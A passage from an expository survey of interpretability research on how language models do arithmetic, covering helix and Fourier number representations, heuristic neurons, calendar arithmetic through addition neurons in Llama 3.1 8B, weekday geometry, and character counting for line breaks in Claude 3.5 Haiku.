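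$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

The first is a position on a line, and each cosine and sine together give a position on a circle. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for a line combined with four circles. (One of the nine does nothing, since the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number.)

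On each circle, adding two numbers means adding two turns, as in the Clock algorithm of the toy networks. For 36 and 59, the turns are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Added | What it says about the sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1, the same as 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 15/10, the same as 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95 or 195 |

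The last circle alone nearly determines the answer, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. As in the toy networks, the other circles widen the gap between neighbouring numbers. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which fall at the same point on the last circle.

A line alone would be too imprecise to explain how accurately GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but when they added numbers by adding positions along this line, they got fewer than 20 percent of sums up to 100 right. GPT-J gets more than 80 percent right.

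### How well the helix fits

The researchers tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activity at that number with the helix's approximation of the activity for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they also patched in the full original activity, a nine-term polynomial approximation of it, and an approximation using the nine directions along which the activity varies most. They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

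| Task | Full activity | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the full activity. It does worse than the nine main directions on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain something the helix leaves out.

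A flexible enough formula could fit almost anything, so the helix fit needed controls. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect when patched into the model, and one fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still worked on the rest. Deleting the helix directions from the activity at the number damaged addition about as much as deleting all of that activity. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

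### What the Clock account leaves out

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine these into a helix for $a+b$, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads produce about 84 percent of the heads' combined effect. The helix for $a+b$ also passes a patching test at the last position. At some layers, patching with its nine quantities works better than patching with the 27 main directions of the activity.

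Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs carry out the middle step, combining the helices for the two addends into the helix for the sum. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition formulas, but finding a circle for the sum doesn't establish this, because the Pizza algorithm produces one too.

Their analysis of individual neurons doesn't explain where the sum comes from either. They selected the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1 percent of the total, which are enough for GPT-J to complete 80 percent of the prompts. They then fitted each neuron's input with a formula made of linear and periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With these formulas in place of the real inputs, the model did about three quarters as well. But the formula already includes $a+b$ as a variable, so a good fit can't show how the model computed it. Each formula also has 27 constants, or about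 124,000 across the selected neurons, which is far fewer than the number of weights in GPT-J but still far too many for a person to follow.

The account is weaker still for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. It represents numbers on a helix, but patching in a helix for the sum has less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama also uses other methods, perhaps because its MLPs can multiply two signals.

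The account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model answers with a wrong number, the number is too small by exactly 10 in 46 percent of cases and too large by exactly 10 in 28 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. The logits also slope downwards as the numbers get larger, which explains why answers that are too small are more common. Failure to carry the one does not seem to explain the answers that are 10 too small, because they are no more common when the last digits add up to more than 10.

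### Thousands of simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but reached a very different conclusion. They argue that the models have no general method for arithmetic and instead rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the operands and promote matching answers.

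One neuron in Llama 3 8B is highly active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates this neuron and many others that respond to different patterns. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Other heuristic neurons respond to a property of only one operand, such as whether it is even, and often pass information to later layers without directly promoting an answer.

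To find these neurons, the researchers first patched whole layers and heads. The parts they identified account for 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. They then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and late MLP layers are enough for correct arithmetic.

For each neuron, an automatic procedure compared the prompts on which the neuron did most to promote the right answer with the prompts that fit a rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". If the overlap was more than 60 percent, the procedure labelled the neuron with that rule. In Llama 3 8B, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation received at least one label. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons' activity, and they acknowledge that this builds human expectations into the result.

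On prompts that fit the rule, switching off all the neurons with a given label lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and the drop was smaller on other prompts. Switching off the neurons that matched a particular prompt lowered accuracy more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

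These experiments show that the neurons matter and that the labels help predict when they do, but they are weaker evidence that the labels fully describe the neurons. A neuron gets its label because it is useful on prompts that fit the rule, so we would expect removing it to hurt performance on those prompts whatever else the neuron does. A stricter test, which Nikankin and colleagues did not run, would be to replace each neuron's activity with the activity its rule predicts.

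Their account also explains mistakes less well. They expected the model to fail on prompts that match too few heuristic neurons, but the prompts it got wrong matched more of them, on average, than the prompts it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker in the failures.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes "36+59=" using attribution graphs, which break a model's activity into features that a person can name and estimate how strongly each affects later ones. According to *Circuit Tracing*, a review of the work, some features detect properties of the two numbers, some act as lookup tables for pairs of digits, and others represent properties of the sum. *Paper of the Day*, another summary, also distinguishes features by their precision, with some for the last digit,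 some for an exact range and some for a fuzzy range.

The calculation follows two paths. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a lookup feature for 6 and 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together, they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

This method doesn't require carrying a one. The lookup feature supplies only the final 5, and the estimate determines whether the answer is 85, 95 or 105. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, but an estimate of 88 would lead to 85 instead of 95. A model that adds this way should therefore make errors of exactly 10, as GPT-J does. The two paths resemble the slow and fast waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

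The last-digit path is easy to follow because there are only 100 pairs of digits, or 55 if the order doesn't matter, so the complete table would fit on a page. Symmetry has little to do with this, since a table for an arbitrary operation on ten digits would be no longer and no harder to read.

### Waves or rules

The helix and the heuristics conflict less than they seem to. Take a neuron that is active whenever the sum $s$ ends in 5. The rule "the answer ends in 5" describes it, but so does a sum of waves:

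$$\frac1{10}\left[1+2\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}+2\cos\frac{4\pi(s-5)}{10}+2\cos\frac{6\pi(s-5)}{10}+2\cos\frac{8\pi(s-5)}{10}+\cos\pi(s-5)\right].$$

This equals 1 if $s$ ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. Its waves have periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, and similar formulas exist for every other pattern in the last digit. The periods of 10, 5 and 2, which are in the helix, are enough to separate the right digit clearly from the others. With the same weights as above, and without the factor of one tenth, those three waves give a score of 5 to the right digit and at most 1.2 to any other. A neuron can therefore both follow a rule and use waves, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models have Fourier features, and regard them as one part of a more complicated mechanism.

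The two descriptions sometimes make different predictions. A neuron that follows a single wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5 should also respond to sums ending in 4 or 6, at 81 percent of full strength, while a neuron that follows the rule should not respond to those sums. A wave of period 100 that peaks between 150 and 180 should also peak between 50 and 80.

The two accounts differ more in what they imply about the neurons as a group. If the helix account is right, thousands of neurons depend on the same few circles, and a short description of the circles should predict what all of them do. If the neurons follow unrelated rules, the shortest accurate description is a long list of rules. Researchers could compare the accounts by writing both descriptions using half of the possible sums, predicting every neuron's activity on the other half, and running the model with the predictions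 in place of the real activity. The better description would preserve more of the model's accuracy with fewer constants. Kantamneni and Tegmark have done something like this for waves, but there is no matching result for rules.

Another test is to rotate the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 by the amounts that correspond to adding 3, while leaving the line and the largest circle unchanged. If the model computes with the circles, the last digit of its answer should increase by 3 modulo 10, whatever the original sum was, and the answer's approximate size should stay the same.

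Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, ran related tests and got opposite results in two models. They searched for a small set of directions along which swapping the activity between two prompts also swaps the answers, then ranked these directions by how closely they line up with Fourier features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 11 of 16 directions recovered about 84 percent of the full set's effect. In Gemma4-12B-it, a more recent Google model, the top 11 of 22 recovered only 23 percent and the other 11 recovered 7 percent, so most of the effect required both halves together. Steering along the Fourier features themselves made the intended answer the model's top answer 52 percent of the time in Llama, but only about 5 percent of the time in Gemma, which is close to chance.

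The importance of Fourier features depends on the model. Even in Llama, the top 11 directions align only loosely with the Fourier features, with an average squared cosine of 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match. So the 84 percent doesn't mean that Fourier features alone account for most of the answer.

### A model that writes one digit at a time

One possible reason for the difference is that Gemma writes its answers digit by digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark had pointed out that such a model needs an extra method for combining the digits.

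Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into 9 that affect the choice of the next digit and 13 that the output layer cannot read. The 13 hidden directions still carry the number. Suppose the answer to one prompt is 52 and the answer to another is 57. If the experimenter copies the hidden part from the second prompt into the first, Gemma should still write 5, because both numbers start with it, but then write 7 instead of 2. Across many such pairs, the first digit almost never changed, and the second became the one from the other prompt in 77.6 percent of cases. Gemma has therefore worked out much of the answer before it writes the first digit, and it stores the rest in the hidden directions.

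A person can follow this description, and it passes a causal test, although the directions are mostly not Fourier features. It covers how Gemma stores the answer but not how Gemma calculates it.

### Where the periods come from

Each toy network learned its own key frequencies, but language models largely share the same ones. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The embeddings of other tokens did not match in this way.

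Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that agreement of this kind can mean very little. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including large language models, older word embeddings, and a simple count of how often each number occurs in a body of text. The count does no arithmetic; it has these peaks because the frequencies of numbers in text follow a decimal pattern.

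A peak at period 10 means only that the average embedding depends on the last digit. For a linear formula to recover a number's last digit, the numbers that share that digit must also lie close together. Suppose an embedding places each number from 0 to 99 on a line, at its last digit plus $B$ times its tens digit. The averages for successive last digits are one unit apart whatever $B$ is, so the total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers doesn't depend on $B$. If $B$ is 0.01, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.09. If $B$ is 100, they range from 3 to 903, with numbers ending in other digits between them.

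To find out what makes the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, which they altered in various ways. The table shows how accurately a linear formula predicts the last digit from a transformer's embedding, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---:|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
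| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

All these versions produced nearly the same Fourier peaks. How often each number appears is enough to produce the peaks, but a readable last digit depends on the words and other numbers around it. Architecture also mattered. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger wave pattern at period 10 than the transformer but scored about 0 until the researchers added connections that let information bypass its layers. The training algorithm had a smaller effect. Switching from Muon to AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1 but slightly raised another architecture's.

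These results weaken any argument that relies only on Fourier peaks. They weaken the work of Nanda and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues less, because both groups also removed the waves and measured how the models' answers changed.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and the result depended on how the tokeniser split the numbers. Both optimisers produced clear peaks and almost perfectly readable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 when numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens. With numbers below 1,000, which need only one token each, the frequencies varied from run to run and the remainders were unreadable. The single-token result agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-2-XL did not learn Fourier features from addition alone.

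Splitting numbers into three-digit tokens makes addition modular. To add 417,865 and 250,340, a model has to work out that 865 + 340 = 1,205, so the answer ends in 205 and the one is carried. Apart from the carry, each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. If each number is a single token, the task involves no modular addition.

The number base also affects which features a model learns. Models trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the remainders were unreadable. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of different primes, so a sum modulo 10 splits into independent sums modulo 2 and 5. A sum modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2. But addition modulo 16 is just as symmetric as addition modulo 10 or 15, so exact symmetry was not enough to give these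 models the same readable features.

### Readable operands, unreadable sum

A model can have a feature for each operand without having one for the sum. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-1B on additions with numbers of up to 15 digits, and it got 94 percent of new sums of that length right. They then gave it pairs of numbers below 1,000 and tried to use linear formulas to read last digits from its activity just before it answered. The formulas gave the correct last digit 87.0 percent of the time for the first number and 98.1 percent for the second, but only 12.7 percent for the sum, where guessing would give 10 percent.

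This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every language model builds a circle for the sum just before it answers, as GPT-J appears to. But a linear formula can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, and the model might also work out the last digit later, while writing the answer. Barman and colleagues did not intervene on the model's activity, so their result doesn't show what the model does instead.

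They also trained a version of the model with extra numerical inputs and objectives, which made the last digit of the sum readable 84.8 percent of the time. This version was 27 percent accurate on numbers one or two digits longer than any in training, compared with 0.1 percent for the ordinary model. Its accuracy was only 0.1 percent with three or four extra digits, so a readable feature for the sum was not enough to produce a method that works at any length.

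Barman and colleagues also asked a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to add numbers by following a simple written procedure and to record every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but recorded the correct steps for only 24 of them. In a typical case, its recorded steps for adding 55,900 and 40,560 led to 100,000. But it gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it must have found the sum in some other way.

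## Whether language models compute with the circles and curves they contain

The modular addition network studied by Nanda and colleagues represents numbers as points on circles and adds them by rotation. A language model can contain similar circles without using rotation to get its answers. The toy results make it easy to confuse whether a model's activity has a simple shape with whether the model computes by operating on that shape.

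Suppose a calendar is printed as a wheel, with the twelve months around the edge. Someone could find the month six months after August by turning the wheel halfway round, or by reading off that August is month 8, adding 6 on paper to get 14, and subtracting 12. Smudging August would ruin both methods, but only turning depends on the wheel being round. An experimenter therefore can't tell which method a model uses just by damaging its representation of the months.

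### Circles for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports such circles in language models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A circle needs two dimensions, and an autoencoder tends to cover it with many similar directions, so they grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activity from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, had circles for days of the week and months. The researchers found few other readable features of this kind, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses them.

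They then wrote prompts that require arithmetic with the months and weekdays the circles represent, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B completed 143 of the 144 month prompts and 29 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly. Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 got 10 and 8, and guessing would give about 12 and 7, so GPT-2 can't do the calculation even though it has the circles.

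In the two models that can do the task, Engels and colleagues found the plane in which the weekdays lie on a circle, moved the activity at "Monday" to another day's position in that plane, and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activity from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions that no weekday occupies, at different angles and distances from the centre, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

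These models may do modular addition on the circle. August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months, or half a turn, gives 60 degrees, which is February. Engels and colleagues pointed out that the task is equivalent to modular addition, and they took their interventions as evidence that the circles are the basic unit of computation. But the interventions changed only the day or month in the question. They show that later layers read the day or month from the circle's plane, but they don't show how the model does the addition. A model that converts August to 8 and then adds in some other format would pass the same test.

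### August as the number 8

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the guess on Llama 3.1 8B and found it was wrong. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, in much the same way as it answers "6+8=", and then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it does not answer by rotating around the circle. The researchers asked about intervals of up to 24 months. When the month's number and the interval add up to 12 or less, as in three months after June, the model is always right. When they add up to more than 12, its accuracy falls to 55 percent, and for sums above 24 it is 31 percent. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other, so a model that rotated around it should not be less accurate on these questions.

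Feucht and colleagues looked for where the calculation happens by searching for small sets of directions along which they could swap one piece of information between two prompts. For example, they copied the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the directions carry only the month, the model should answer December. At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18 of 32, swapping along eight directions for the month gave the expected answer 93 percent of the time, and swapping along eight for the interval did so 98 percent of the time. Just after this MLP, swapping the month mostly stopped working, but swapping the answer along eight directions worked 85 percent of the time, so this MLP must combine the month and the interval. The same change occurred at the same layer for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary addition, although the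 two numbers in an addition were harder to separate.

This method fits its directions to the desired result, which raises the problem Sutter and colleagues identified with flexible maps. But the map here is linear and, for the months of the year, uses only eight of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The researchers also tested it on prompt pairs they had kept out of the fitting.

They also looked for the month circle and found it at the word "August" across the model's layers. At the end of the prompt, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the month and the interval. But they searched only the five directions in which the activity varied most, so they could have missed a faint circle.

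Copying activity between tasks gave stronger evidence. If the model represents the result of "6+8=" as an ordinary number, copying that 14 into any question about months should make the model answer February. Copying of this kind produced the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers correctly without any copying.

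The reverse patch distinguishes the two hypotheses more clearly. If the model had already computed February by rotating around a circle, copying its result into an addition prompt should not produce the number 14, but the model tends to output 14. The model also distinguishes a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both mean September, and the patch never makes the name of a month more likely. Across all the month questions, the model output the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these larger answers occur because calendar sums are small and the model never has to represent their hundreds digit.

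Patching also helps to locate the model's mistakes. The model fails to name the month twenty months after October, but when the researchers copied its intermediate result into an addition prompt, it output 30, the correct sum. Among the month questions that the model got wrong, 63 percent of patches produced the correct sum. Many of the mistakes therefore happen when the model converts the sum to a month. This step is less reliable than the addition, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does it.

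### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The sum has the decimal structure that other researchers had found in language models. Feucht and colleagues trained linear formulas on ordinary addition to read the sum as a position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same formulas to calendar questions, they found circles with decimal periods there too. The circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 give only the sum's last digit. They can't determine the month on their own, because 4, 14 and 24 all end in 4 but stand for April, February and December.

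The researchers then changed the positions on the circles to those of a different sum. Four months after March is July, with a sum of 7, so changing the sum to 6 should make the model answer June. Averaged over all the prompts, the intended month became much more likely. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to get this result, and individual prompts varied a lot. The change worked well for most targets with "seven months after January" but had little effect with "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where the work took place, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of this exaggeration. At their natural size, the circles may not be enough to determine the answer.

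The evidence from individual neurons doesn't depend on this exaggeration. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write mainly to the directions carrying the answer to an addition. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, after the researchers switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer.

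| Task | No change | Others off | The 28 off | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

So 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to all four tasks. The neurons in the other 31 layers stayed on throughout. With the 28 off, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts of it must contribute to the answer. Switching off the 28 also lowered accuracy on a differently worded question, about the weekday of a deadline, from 41 to 22 percent.

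The 28 neurons fall into six clusters, one for each period. A neuron whose activity repeats every five numbers also writes to the circle with period 5. The clusters write in directions at right angles to each other. Within a cluster, each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle whose length depends on the neuron's activity, and the arrows add up to one that points to the sum. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows on the circle with period 5 add up to one that points towards 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

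These neurons also suggest how the model combines its two inputs, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The angle formulas for adding two numbers on a circle require products, and a neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream, after passing one through a function similar to ReLU. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the interval. In one of these 17, the first reading is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the interval is one more than a multiple of five. Both are active for six hours after 15:00, and the sum, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. For ordinary addition, however, which is the task the researchers used to select the neurons, both readings depend on both numbers in all 28.

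Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only this pair moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. This supports the explanation that short periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers.

The account fits weekdays least neatly. The patching results make most sense if Monday is 5, but steering along the circles works best if Saturday is 0, which would make Monday 2. Neither matches the expected numbering, in which Monday is 1. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

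Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the month questions. In all three models, changing the activity at the words of the question had the most effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Changing the activity at the end of the prompt towards a different answer had the most effect in the last third. One would expect this order from Feucht and colleagues' work, but a model that computed by rotating a circle could show it too.

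Newer models also reuse one arrangement of numbers for several tasks, though its orientation and scale differ from task to task. Juan and colleagues had Gemma4-12B-it add and subtract numbers in text and in images. Copying the number directions unchanged from one task to another recovered on average 45.5 percent of the causal effect. Rotating and rescaling them first raised this to 91.4 percent. They found the same kind of structure in Ministral-3-14B. Nobody has reported whether either model answers calendar questions through ordinary addition.

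### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle drawn through the points for the seven days of the week also includes many positions between them. If the model uses the circle as a continuous scale, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as midnight or uncertainty about the day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the shape matters for behaviour. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activity for each answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". Moving the activity along the curve shifted probability steadily from one day to the next, whereas moving it in a straight line between two days made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also matched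 differences between the model's outputs better than straight-line distances did. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line, and for months it was 0.89 and 0.53.

Layer 28 comes long after the addition in layer 18 and after the circle for the answer has formed, so the curve there arranges finished answers. Moving along the curve changes the model's answer, which is useful for controlling the model but doesn't reveal how it arrived at the answer.

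Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, repeated the experiment near the start of the model, at layer 2. They took neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activity at the weekday around the ring in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each weekday, like the spokes of a wheel. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to a small step along the ring between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

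Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" moves the activity towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same effect with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

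The shifts also had almost no effect on the time the model predicted. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction that separates early from late, with the component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the plane of the ring.

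Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't produce activity in the gap between them either. As sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became more evenly balanced, the activity moved inwards along the spoke of one of the days, and its radius was 21 to 27 percent smaller when neither day was favoured. The spokes of neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly, but the pattern was clear for days two or three apart.

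Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week, because sentences written for an experiment might not include the cases where a model uses the gaps between days. At first the activity for each day looked widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activity of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23 times the radius, leaving seven separate clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the context, which moves all seven days together, and very little from movement around the ring.

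These results weaken the case for a continuous ring more than the case for arithmetic on it. Seven separate points are enough for adding whole days, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses only 113 points on each of its circles. The evidence against rotation comes from Feucht and colleagues' patching experiments and neuron analysis. The seven spokes are also a reason to be careful with fitted curves, because describing the weekdays as a smooth scale would wrongly predict what happens between the days.

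Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies positions that a model normally uses. Weekday names also make separate states easier to find, because the concept has only seven values.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The shape of a curve is more useful to a model when the quantity it represents has many closely spaced values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines.

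Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model must count the characters already in the line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. It has to work out these numbers itself because its input consists of tokens of varying length. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take ten more with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line.

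Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity after the first layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. A straight line would be little use for the comparison that the model has to make, although a linear formula predicts the count from the activity with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along one.

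An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. If the character count and the line width were represented as points on a straight line, this would amount to multiplying the count by the width. A line of text with 45 of 50 characters would score 2,250 and one with 45 of 100 would score 4,500, so the score would be higher for the line with more room left.

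A circle shows why a curve does better. Suppose that a count of $i$ characters lies at the angle $\theta i$ and a width of $k$ characters at the angle $\theta k$. The head's weights can turn the count forwards by the equivalent of $d$ characters before the comparison. The score is then

$$\cos\theta(k-i-d),$$

which reaches its maximum when exactly $d$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

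If $\theta$ is one degree and $d$ is 5, a line with five characters left scores 1 and a line with twenty left scores only slightly less, 0.97. Adding a faster circle would widen the gap, as in the toy networks. The real curve represents large counts less precisely than small ones, so it isn't made of exact circles. Still, waves explain at most 10 percent less of its variation than the best set of the same number of directions.

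Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, whose weights turn the curves in this way. Each head attends to the previous line break most strongly when a particular number of characters remains, and that number differs between heads. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of three heads distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, given one place where the line breaks and one where it doesn't, this boundary ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time.

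They also explained roughly how the model gets the count. Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average of about four characters per token, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs of several heads add up to a curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

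Interventions support the account. Deleting the six dimensions of the curve substantially increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the model's activity at a count of 42 characters with the average activity at a different count changed whether the model broke the line, and replacing only those six dimensions was enough to cause this change.

The researchers' account of the mechanism predicts some of the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and it helped them find a new kind of mistake. They noticed that some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in listings of changes to computer code, where it marks a place from which the count might restart. When they put "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a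 moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs used in code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model chooses a line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles a next word that takes several tokens. They studied one model, which outsiders cannot inspect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends the work to open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

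Line breaking also has a symmetry. Adding ten characters to both the current count and the line width leaves the number of characters remaining unchanged, so the decision is the same. This symmetry holds only over a limited range and the counts do not wrap around, so they don't form a group. Still, line breaking is an example from ordinary text where a shift symmetry, a curve close to a sum of waves and a readable mechanism occur together.

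### What the toy networks got wrong and right

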